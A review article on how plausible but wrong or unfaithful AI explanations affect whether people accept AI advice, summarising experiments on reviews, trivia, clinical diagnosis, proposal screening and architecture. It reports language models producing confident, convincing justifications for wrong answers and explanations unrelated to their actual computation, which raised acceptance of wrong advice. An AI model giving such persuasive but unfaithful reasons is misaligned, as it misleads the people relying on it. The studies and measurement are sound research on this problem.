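# Wrong but plausible explanations and their effect on user reliance in human-AI teams

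## What is a wrong but plausible explanation, and how is reliance on it measured?

Many computer systems now advise people who still make the final decision. A program estimates whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay or whether a hotel review is fake, and a doctor, loan officer or moderator accepts or rejects the estimate. Researchers call the person and the system a human-AI team. The system often shows an explanation with its recommendation. An explanation can be anything a system shows to account for its output or behaviour, such as a sentence of reasons, highlighted words in a text, a plan, or sample runs of a robot. Designers hope, among other things, that people will notice when the reasons make no sense and reject the advice.

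Many authors confuse two properties of explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping them apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about programs that process language. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the system produced its output, whether or not that output is right. For example, a separate text generator trained on reasons that people wrote and attached to a classifier will produce reasons that sound human, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the program's real grounds.

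Large language models (the programs behind chatbots) have made this case common, because the model that gives the answer also writes the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. It also notes that plausibility depends on the reader. A layperson may find a medical explanation full of technical terms convincing even when a doctor would see the flaw at once.

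### Which errors can a reader detect?

"Wrong but plausible" covers several situations, which call for different remedies. Take an invented program that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake.

- *A faithful explanation of a wrong output:* the program labels a genuine review fake because of its exclamation marks, and highlights the exclamation marks.
- *An unfaithful explanation of a wrong output:* the program labels the same review fake because of its exclamation marks, and displays the reason that the reviewer never describes the room.
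- *A false explanation of a right output:* the program correctly labels a fake review fake, and displays the reason that the hotel has no pool, although it has one.

A reader can check an explanation against the review on the screen and what they already know. They can doubt the highlighted exclamation marks, for example, because many real guests write that way. The faithful explanation therefore gives a reader who knows something about the task a fair chance to catch the error. Similarly, when a robot generalises wrongly from a person's examples but truthfully describes what it learned, the person may be able to catch the mistake. A reader can also check the false claim about the pool, but only by looking up the hotel, and one who finds the mistake may then reject a correct label.

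The unfaithful explanation is harder to detect. If the reviewer really does not describe the room, the stated reason will match the review however the reader checks it. The reader may still reject the label on other grounds, but cannot see that the model based it on the exclamation marks. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

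Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the system. A common method is to delete the words that the explanation marks as decisive and run the system again. If the label stays the same, those words were probably not decisive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Some explanation techniques fail such a check, producing the same explanation even after researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. Ordinary users have neither the access nor the time to run these tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests work for large language models, because these models can change their answer when a comma is removed and can answer from stored knowledge after the relevant words are deleted.

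A reader can also misunderstand an explanation that is faithful in the technical sense. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined programs in which one component highlights words in a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The highlighted words count as a faithful explanation because the classifying component saw nothing else. However, the highlighting component could reach a decision itself and pass it on through the position or number of the words. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the pattern of the highlights with the words removed. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%, it recovered the program's decision in 35% to 42% of cases, depending on the program. They note that this does not prove the programs used the hidden signal, but it means that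 a reader who takes the highlighted words for the reasons may be mistaken even when the explanation is formally faithful.

Conversely, an unfaithful explanation can be useful. In the first of their two papers, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides, but users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. An explanation's effect on people's decisions is therefore separate from its faithfulness, and only an experiment with people can measure that effect.

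### The standard experiment

Such experiments measure reliance, or acting on the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that reliance is behaviour, which an experimenter can observe directly. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

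In the usual experiment, participants make a series of decisions with advice from an AI system that is wrong in a known share of cases. Researchers randomly assign them to see the advice alone or with an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a version of this experiment with 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group worked unaided, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations, either as highlighted phrases or as short written arguments.

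Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which left room for complementary performance, where the team is more accurate than either alone. They first measured how well people did alone, about 85% to 87% on the reviews, and then picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time. In the earlier studies they surveyed, the AI had been so much better than the participants that the best policy was always to follow it, and no team had beaten the AI working alone. The pay also gave participants a reason not to accept every AI answer, because they earned five cents for each review they judged correctly and a bonus for passing 90%, which the AI's accuracy alone could not earn them.

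Experimenters can also raise the share of wrong advice well above what the system would produce in use. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but chose each participant's 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This yields more observations of how people treat errors, but participants see a less accurate AI than the real one. Most participants are also not professionals. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI.

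### How accuracy can hide the harm

The simplest measures are the share of right advice that people accept, the share of wrong advice they accept, and the accuracy of their final decisions. Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, but they note that it does not show whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

In an invented example, an AI gives 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong. Because there are only two answers, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation decides correctly. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, these rates rise to 90% and 65%, respectively.

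| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 140) | 112 | 126 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 60) | 30 | 39 |
| Errors caught (of 60) | 30 | 21 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 142 | 147 |
| Discriminability d' | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Criterion c | −0.42 | −0.83 |

Correct decisions rise from 142 to 147, so the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But people catch only 21 wrong recommendations, down from 30. The explanations prevent 14 mistaken rejections and add 9 mistaken acceptances, so they do net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be the case in medicine or criminal justice.

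The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a model that psychologists use for judgements under uncertainty. Each recommendation gives the person some impression of being right. Right recommendations give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the acceptance rate for right advice and F the rate for wrong advice, and let z convert a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Then

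d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two average impressions, measured in standard deviations. A value of zero means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means that the person leans towards acceptance.

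In the example, d' rises only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90, while c falls from −0.42 to −0.83. People have become more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. The cause can't be determined from d' and c, because the values would be the same whether people lowered their threshold for accepting advice or the explanations made every recommendation look better by the same amount.

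The accuracy gain also depends on how often the AI is right, which the experimenter sets. If the invented acceptance rates stay fixed, explanations would raise accuracy by 6 percentage points when the AI is right 84% of the time, as in Bansal and colleagues, and lower it by 2.5 points when the AI is right 50% of the time, as in Schemmer and colleagues. They would have no effect on accuracy at 60%. Real participants would probably adjust to a less accurate AI, but two laboratories could still observe similar behaviour and report opposite effects on accuracy.

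The problem grows as systems improve. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every answer scores 90%. Their measure gives equal weight to the model's right and wrong answers, and to the answers that readers judge correctly and incorrectly without an explanation. A person who accepts everything then scores 0.5, no better than chance.

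Even measures of appropriate reliance can mislead if they combine responses to right and wrong advice in one score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

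### Taking the person's first answer into account

Acceptance rates have a further weakness. Someone who accepts wrong advice may have held the same wrong opinion beforehand, in which case the AI persuaded nobody. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide alone, then show the advice, then allow a revision. They discard the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two scores from the rest:

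- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. They can move in opposite directions, so a single combined score could hide the changes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases produced a higher RAIR than highlighted features did, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

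In an experiment with hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result of borderline statistical significance. RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. They took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it may instead reflect a tendency to keep the first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. With explanations, the rates were 39% and 31%, which suggests that participants may have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, though the study did not test that difference.

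*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates its signal-detection rates on disagreements in the same way. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to commit to an answer first changes the task and may by itself reduce overreliance. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence, so much of what researchers know about reliance concerns people who had already made an initial decision.

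### Why not simply ask people whether they trust the system?

A questionnaire measures trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, though it is much cheaper to run and many studies include one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as being willing to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, and uses "reliance" for what people then do with the advice. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because they have nothing better.

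People's ratings of their own trust and reliance are only loosely related to how they act on AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI was 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same without explanations (4.45) as with them (4.40), but acceptance of right advice after an initial mistake rose by nine percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues also found that participants with more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so a trust rating cannot separate accepting more good advice from accepting more bad advice.

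## Do explanations make people accept AI advice whether or not it is right?

Explanations usually lead people to accept more of an AI's right answers, and in many experiments they also lead people to accept more of its wrong ones. The increase in accepted wrong answers is less consistent, and some studies have not found it.

### Why earlier studies looked encouraging

Before 2021, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. In those that Bansal and colleagues surveyed, however, the AI alone did better still, as four examples show:

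| Task | People alone | People with AI and explanations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

When the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can improve their results without helping them recognise its errors. People judging hotel reviews on their own did little better than chance. Suppose they cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and follow it in 83% of cases. If the AI is right 87% of the time, they are right in 0.83 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0.13, or about 74%, of cases, which is close to what the real teams achieved. If an explanation makes them follow the AI in 90% of cases, their accuracy rises to about 80% only because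 they follow it more often.

A large skill gap also leaves the person with little to contribute. Someone who makes nearly all the AI's mistakes and many others will rarely be able to correct it.

### An AI about as accurate as the people it advised

Bansal and colleagues avoided this by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. Besides the beer and book reviews, they used 20 four-choice questions from a preparation book for the law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these questions right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. Each condition of each task had about 100 participants.

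The AI appeared on the screen under the name Marvin, recommended an answer and displayed its confidence as a percentage. On the reviews, participants could also see how accurate they had been so far. Bansal and colleagues tried three forms of explanation:

- One-sided explanations supported only the recommended answer. On a review that the AI considered positive, the interface highlighted the most positive words.
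- Two-sided explanations supported the runner-up as well, so that the most negative words in the same review appeared in another colour.
- Adaptive explanations were one-sided when the AI's confidence was above its median, which was about 89% on the reviews, and two-sided when it was below.

They also varied who produced the explanations. For the reviews, a program estimated which words had influenced the AI most, and for comparison, one of the researchers picked a single convincing passage for each side. They found no program that could write reasonable arguments about the law-school questions, so one of them shortened the preparation book's explanation of each right answer to at most two sentences, and they wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. Participants who received wrong advice on these questions therefore read an argument for it that a person had written to sound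 as good as the explanation of the right answer.

Every human-AI team did better than both the AI and the unaided participants, whether or not it was given explanations. On beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw one-sided explanations reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On none of the three tasks did any form of explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing only the recommendation and confidence. Participants preferred the researcher's highlights to the program's, but were not significantly more accurate with them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with the researcher's highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw no explanation.

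Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and law-school questions, one-sided explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out. The AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 beer reviews, so the evidence of harm on that task comes from few distinct cases.

Book reviews were an exception, with one-sided explanations raising accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and stopped following it after seeing a few. One participant reported giving up on the AI's advice after two incorrect answers. By contrast, a participant in the beer-review task followed every recommendation after getting several reviews wrong without the AI. In the researchers' sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants had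 mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the law-school questions. This account is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the data, and the three tasks differ in other ways.

### Why did a case for the other side not help?

The adaptive explanations were designed to show people the case for the other answer when the AI was most likely to be wrong. As intended, participants agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

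Bansal and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Participants still had to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes, and people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. The first reason probably mattered little, because seven of the eight wrong recommendations in each review set fell below the confidence threshold and came with highlights for both sides, which served as a warning. However, the same warning accompanied 18 right recommendations, so someone who simply became more suspicious of every two-sided case would have rejected more good advice than bad. To benefit, participants had to distinguish the seven wrong recommendations from the 18 right ones, and the highlights apparently did not help them enough to do that.

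Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words how they had used Marvin's information. In a sample of the answers, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, and 9% said that the highlights helped them skim the text. Only 17 people, about 5%, described using an explanation to judge whether the AI's reasoning was sound. One of them wrote that Marvin sometimes focused on the wrong points, which had made them cautious. More participants may have done this without mentioning it.

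The participants were paid online workers who needed no special knowledge, and they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Bansal and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to experts in high-stakes work or to other ways of presenting an explanation.

### Written reasons from a language model

Chatbots usually give fluent reasons for their answers, even when no one has asked for them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 16 people who thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 instances, and in nine of these the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained an answer, the more they could rely on it. When participants went through the questions again and tried prompts such as asking for sources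 or challenging the reply, they changed their answer in only 3 of 47 instances. Their confidence rose in 19 instances and fell in 8.

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three links to sources, with every combination represented. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, and the researchers asked them not to search the internet.

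Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was right and also why the wrong answer was right, and it wrote a paragraph in both cases. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's. The last two columns give the signal-detection measures discriminability (d') and criterion (c), which are rough because they are calculated from these group averages.

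| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Kim and colleagues found that, without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. With sources, the increases were 6.5 and 8.7 points. They report no significant difference between the effects on agreement with right and wrong answers. In their statistical model, an explanation without sources multiplied the odds of agreement with a right answer by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.60, standard error 0.19).

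Adding explanations lowered the criterion c by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not sources were present, meaning that participants became more willing to accept the AI's answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') hardly changed, rising slightly in one comparison and falling slightly in the other. Adding sources, by contrast, raised d' from clearly negative to slightly positive but barely changed the criterion.

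The negative d' values are unusual because they mean that participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This resulted from Kim and colleagues' choice of questions. They took facts from two children's books of surprising trivia and kept the questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so that participants would need Theta's help. The wrong answer to these questions often seems like the natural one. People might resist wrong answers better on subjects where their intuitions are sound.

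When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants thought it had justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, compared with 2.58 and 2.81 without explanations. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers, even after wrong advice, when confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47. The share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question after a wrong answer dropped from 65% to 28%. In the closing questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, which shows that they treated the presence of reasons as evidence for an answer.

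### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation, and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Kim and colleagues tracked clicks and found that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% when there were no links.

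Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click, rather than because of the sources themselves. Those who clicked spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, about twice as long as those who did not, and 63% of them still ended with the wrong answer when Theta was wrong. The links were also better than those people often get in practice. Kim and colleagues took them from a search engine built on a language model and found them to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they cite other research in which such systems gave inaccurate or invented sources.

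Contradictions within an explanation had a comparable effect. Three of the twelve ChatGPT explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one. For instance, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not.

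About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. This is only slightly below the 73% who accepted wrong answers that came without an explanation, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the extra persuasion that a consistent explanation would have added. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the comparison depends on three particular questions, which may have differed from the other nine in more than the quality of their explanations.

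### Do clinicians fare better?

A person who has no idea how many people live in Brazil has little basis for questioning a confident explanation. Clinicians have years of training to draw on when making a diagnosis, and recent US regulatory guidance called for medical AI to include explanations so that they could use that training to catch its errors.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised test of this idea in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to MDedge, a medical news service, each participant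 assessed nine patients, the first two without AI advice, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

An ordinary model made the predictions in three of the six AI cases, and a systematically biased model made them in the other three. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
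|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did considerable harm, nearly all of it through the recommendation alone, and explanations did not reliably prevent it. Clinicians who saw explanations lost about 2.3 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore does not support the claim that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, or the opposite claim that explanations make clinicians follow such a model more.

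At these averages, AI advice without explanations would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if more than about one case in five received a biased prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes part of the difficulty to the explanations themselves, which clinicians must first understand. A marked region on an X-ray shows where the model found something important, but the clinician must still work out what it found and whether that makes medical sense.

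Other studies in medicine provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and highlighting on the image. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the highlighting, which was not a significant further increase. These are averages over right and wrong predictions, so the highlighting could have raised accuracy for one kind and lowered it for the other, as with the beer reviews. Another of the eight was only a survey, in which 97 clinicians rated the explanations highly for trust.

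A study that tests only correct advice cannot answer this question, because anything that makes people more likely to follow the advice will improve their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice would have different implications, and recommends testing it.

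Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment in Nature Medicine in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions, some of them with explanations from a language model, and concludes that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most earlier studies of physicians working with language models looked at whether the diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influenced their decisions.

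### Screening proposals with and without reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that compared AI recommendations with and without written reasons, in a setting where nobody can look up the right answer. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals for social innovations that had been submitted to a competition run by MIT Solve, an initiative of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some evaluators worked alone, others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

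Of the 228 participants, 72 were experts and 156 were not, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, where several of the researchers work. Press accounts describe all 228 as experienced evaluators. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about experienced professionals than those accounts imply.

In a study by Lane and colleagues of 3,002 screening decisions, evaluators with AI support were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding written reasons to the recommendations increased compliance further but did not improve the quality of decisions. Evaluators agreed with the AI more when its text was persuasive and when its judgements on different criteria fitted together. The researchers conclude that people treated a coherent story as a sign of sound judgement. In an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane,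 Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), evaluators followed advice with reasons 12 percentage points more often than bare advice on subjective criteria.

The versions of the study differ on whether advice with reasons helped evaluators at all. In the 2025 abstract, evaluators in both AI groups did better than those working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. In both accounts, recommendations with reasons were no better than bare ones.

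The reasons also changed the kind of error evaluators made. Wright reports that the reasons made evaluators particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, adds that they also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. It reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without reasons, compared with 54% for those who never saw the AI's recommendations. If these figures are right, most of the shift towards the AI came from the recommendations alone, and the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

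That change could hurt a funder looking for unusual ideas, because a rejected proposal usually disappears while a weak one that advances will face further review. A bank screening for fraud might welcome the same shift towards caution. According to Okoone, "wrong" advice in this experiment was advice that disagreed with the judgement of four human experts, and a proposal that they liked may still have failed in practice.

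### How large and how consistent is the effect?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that summarises their meta-analysis, reports that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were heavily concentrated in tasks where a person and an AI had to decide together. In one example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

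The people in that example gained 14 points from the AI, so the poor result comes from comparing the team with its stronger member. That result also shows that the complementary performance in Bansal and colleagues' experiment is not the usual outcome. But an average over all kinds of human-AI teams cannot isolate the effect of explanations. Three of the experiments described so far do isolate it, and they give separate results for right and wrong advice. One of them, the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

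| Percentage-point change in accuracy when explanations were added | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, paragraph of reasons, no sources | +11.0 | −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, paragraph of reasons, with sources | +6.5 | −8.7 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words | +9.3 | −2.4 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations | +1.5 | +2.3 |

In every row, explanations helped people do better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, prose explanations made them do worse by 5 to 9 points, while the changes for highlighted words and for medical images were small enough to be chance. Explanations therefore do cause overreliance, but the effect is moderate and often smaller than that of the recommendation itself, which lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points before they saw any explanation.

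The effect also does not always make people less accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, if the rates in the table held, explanations without sources would raise average accuracy unless Theta was wrong more than about 70% of the time. With sources, the threshold would be about 43%. Most systems in use are wrong far less often than that. The case against such explanations therefore depends on accepted errors doing more harm than rejected right answers, or on people being able to do better another way, such as by checking a source.

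In the beer reviews, highlighted words alone were enough to lower accuracy on wrong advice, so the table does not show that only prose persuades. The experiments also differ in who took part, how hard the questions were and whether people found out about their mistakes. The effort of checking an explanation may matter more than its format. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task oneself, and people accepted the AI's answer. In experiments with mazes, where people could check some explanations at a glance, explanations reduced overreliance.

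None of these experiments separates the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of a false explanation. Theta's wrong answers came with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written to defend them, and Marvin's wrong answers to law-school questions came with one written by a researcher. Participants may have accepted the wrong answers because they trusted the answers themselves, because they believed the specific claims in the explanations, or because any paragraph would have reassured them.

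## What happens when the explanation itself is false?

Researchers can separate the effect of a false explanation from that of a wrong answer by keeping the answer correct and changing only the explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Be Fooled*, in which 160 adults in the United States sorted photographs of buildings by architectural style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian).

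Participants first read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. They were then split into four groups of 40 and classified twelve more. One group had no help, one saw the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw the answer with a false explanation. Finally, everyone classified six more buildings without help. The AI's answer was always right, so the experiment tested false explanations only when they accompanied correct answers.

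OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which were at most three sentences long. The false ones described a different style from the one in the AI's answer. They mentioned features visible in the photograph, so participants could not refute them just by looking at the building. Participants could, however, reopen the style descriptions with one click.

| Help in the main task | Accuracy with this help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Change from first to last test | Score for describing the styles |
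|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer and false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

Participants who read false explanations were right 6.5 percentage points less often than those who read correct ones, a statistically significant difference. They were right only 1.9 points less often than those who saw the answer alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the AI was always right, participants' accuracy was also the rate at which they accepted its answers. Those who read false explanations accepted about six in seven answers, even though the reason described a different style. This did no harm here, but it suggests that a mismatch between answer and reason is a weak warning to readers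 who do not know the subject.

### What do people know afterwards?

A person who accepts a right answer for a false reason may apply that reason to a later case without AI help. Spitzer and colleagues expected false explanations to leave people worse at the task. On the final test, participants who had read false explanations scored 63.3%, compared with 65.4% for those who had seen only answers, a difference well within chance. The test therefore does not support the claim in their abstract that false explanations left people worse at the task.

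The group with false explanations scored 9.2 points below the group with correct ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Most of that gap probably existed before anyone read an explanation. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score gives starting scores of about 59% for the group with correct explanations and 52% for the group with false ones. The first group then improved by 13.7 points and the second by 11.2.

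Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points in the group with false explanations and by 22.5 points in the group that had seen only answers. Both groups had lost access to AI answers that were always correct, and that loss accounts for the drop even if the false explanations did no harm.

The descriptions of each style that participants wrote in their own words at the end provide better evidence of harm. A language model scored these descriptions, in good agreement with two human raters. Participants who had read false explanations averaged 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers. The planned one-sided test for a decrease gave a p-value of 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.09. The group with false explanations did not score significantly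 lower than the group with correct explanations or the group with no help.

Participants may have learned to recognise the styles while picking up wrong ideas about what defines them. Twelve correctly labelled photographs can teach the styles without any explanation, and the group that saw only labels improved as much as any other. But a person who learns from the labels and ignores the text will have trouble explaining their choice to someone else or classifying a building that looks unlike the examples.

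The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment only shows what people retain for a few minutes. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that longer exposure would entrench the misunderstandings. But it might also give people more chances to discover them, particularly if they found out which of their answers were wrong.

### False explanations of both right and wrong advice

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) varied the correctness of the AI's advice and of its explanation separately. They recruited 136 people, many of them through birdwatching and conservation groups, to identify the birds in twelve photographs. Participants first named each species on their own, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of each set came with a correct explanation. For some participants the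 explanation was a short description of the bird's features, and for others it was the three photographs that the system rated as most similar.

A separate identification test divided participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

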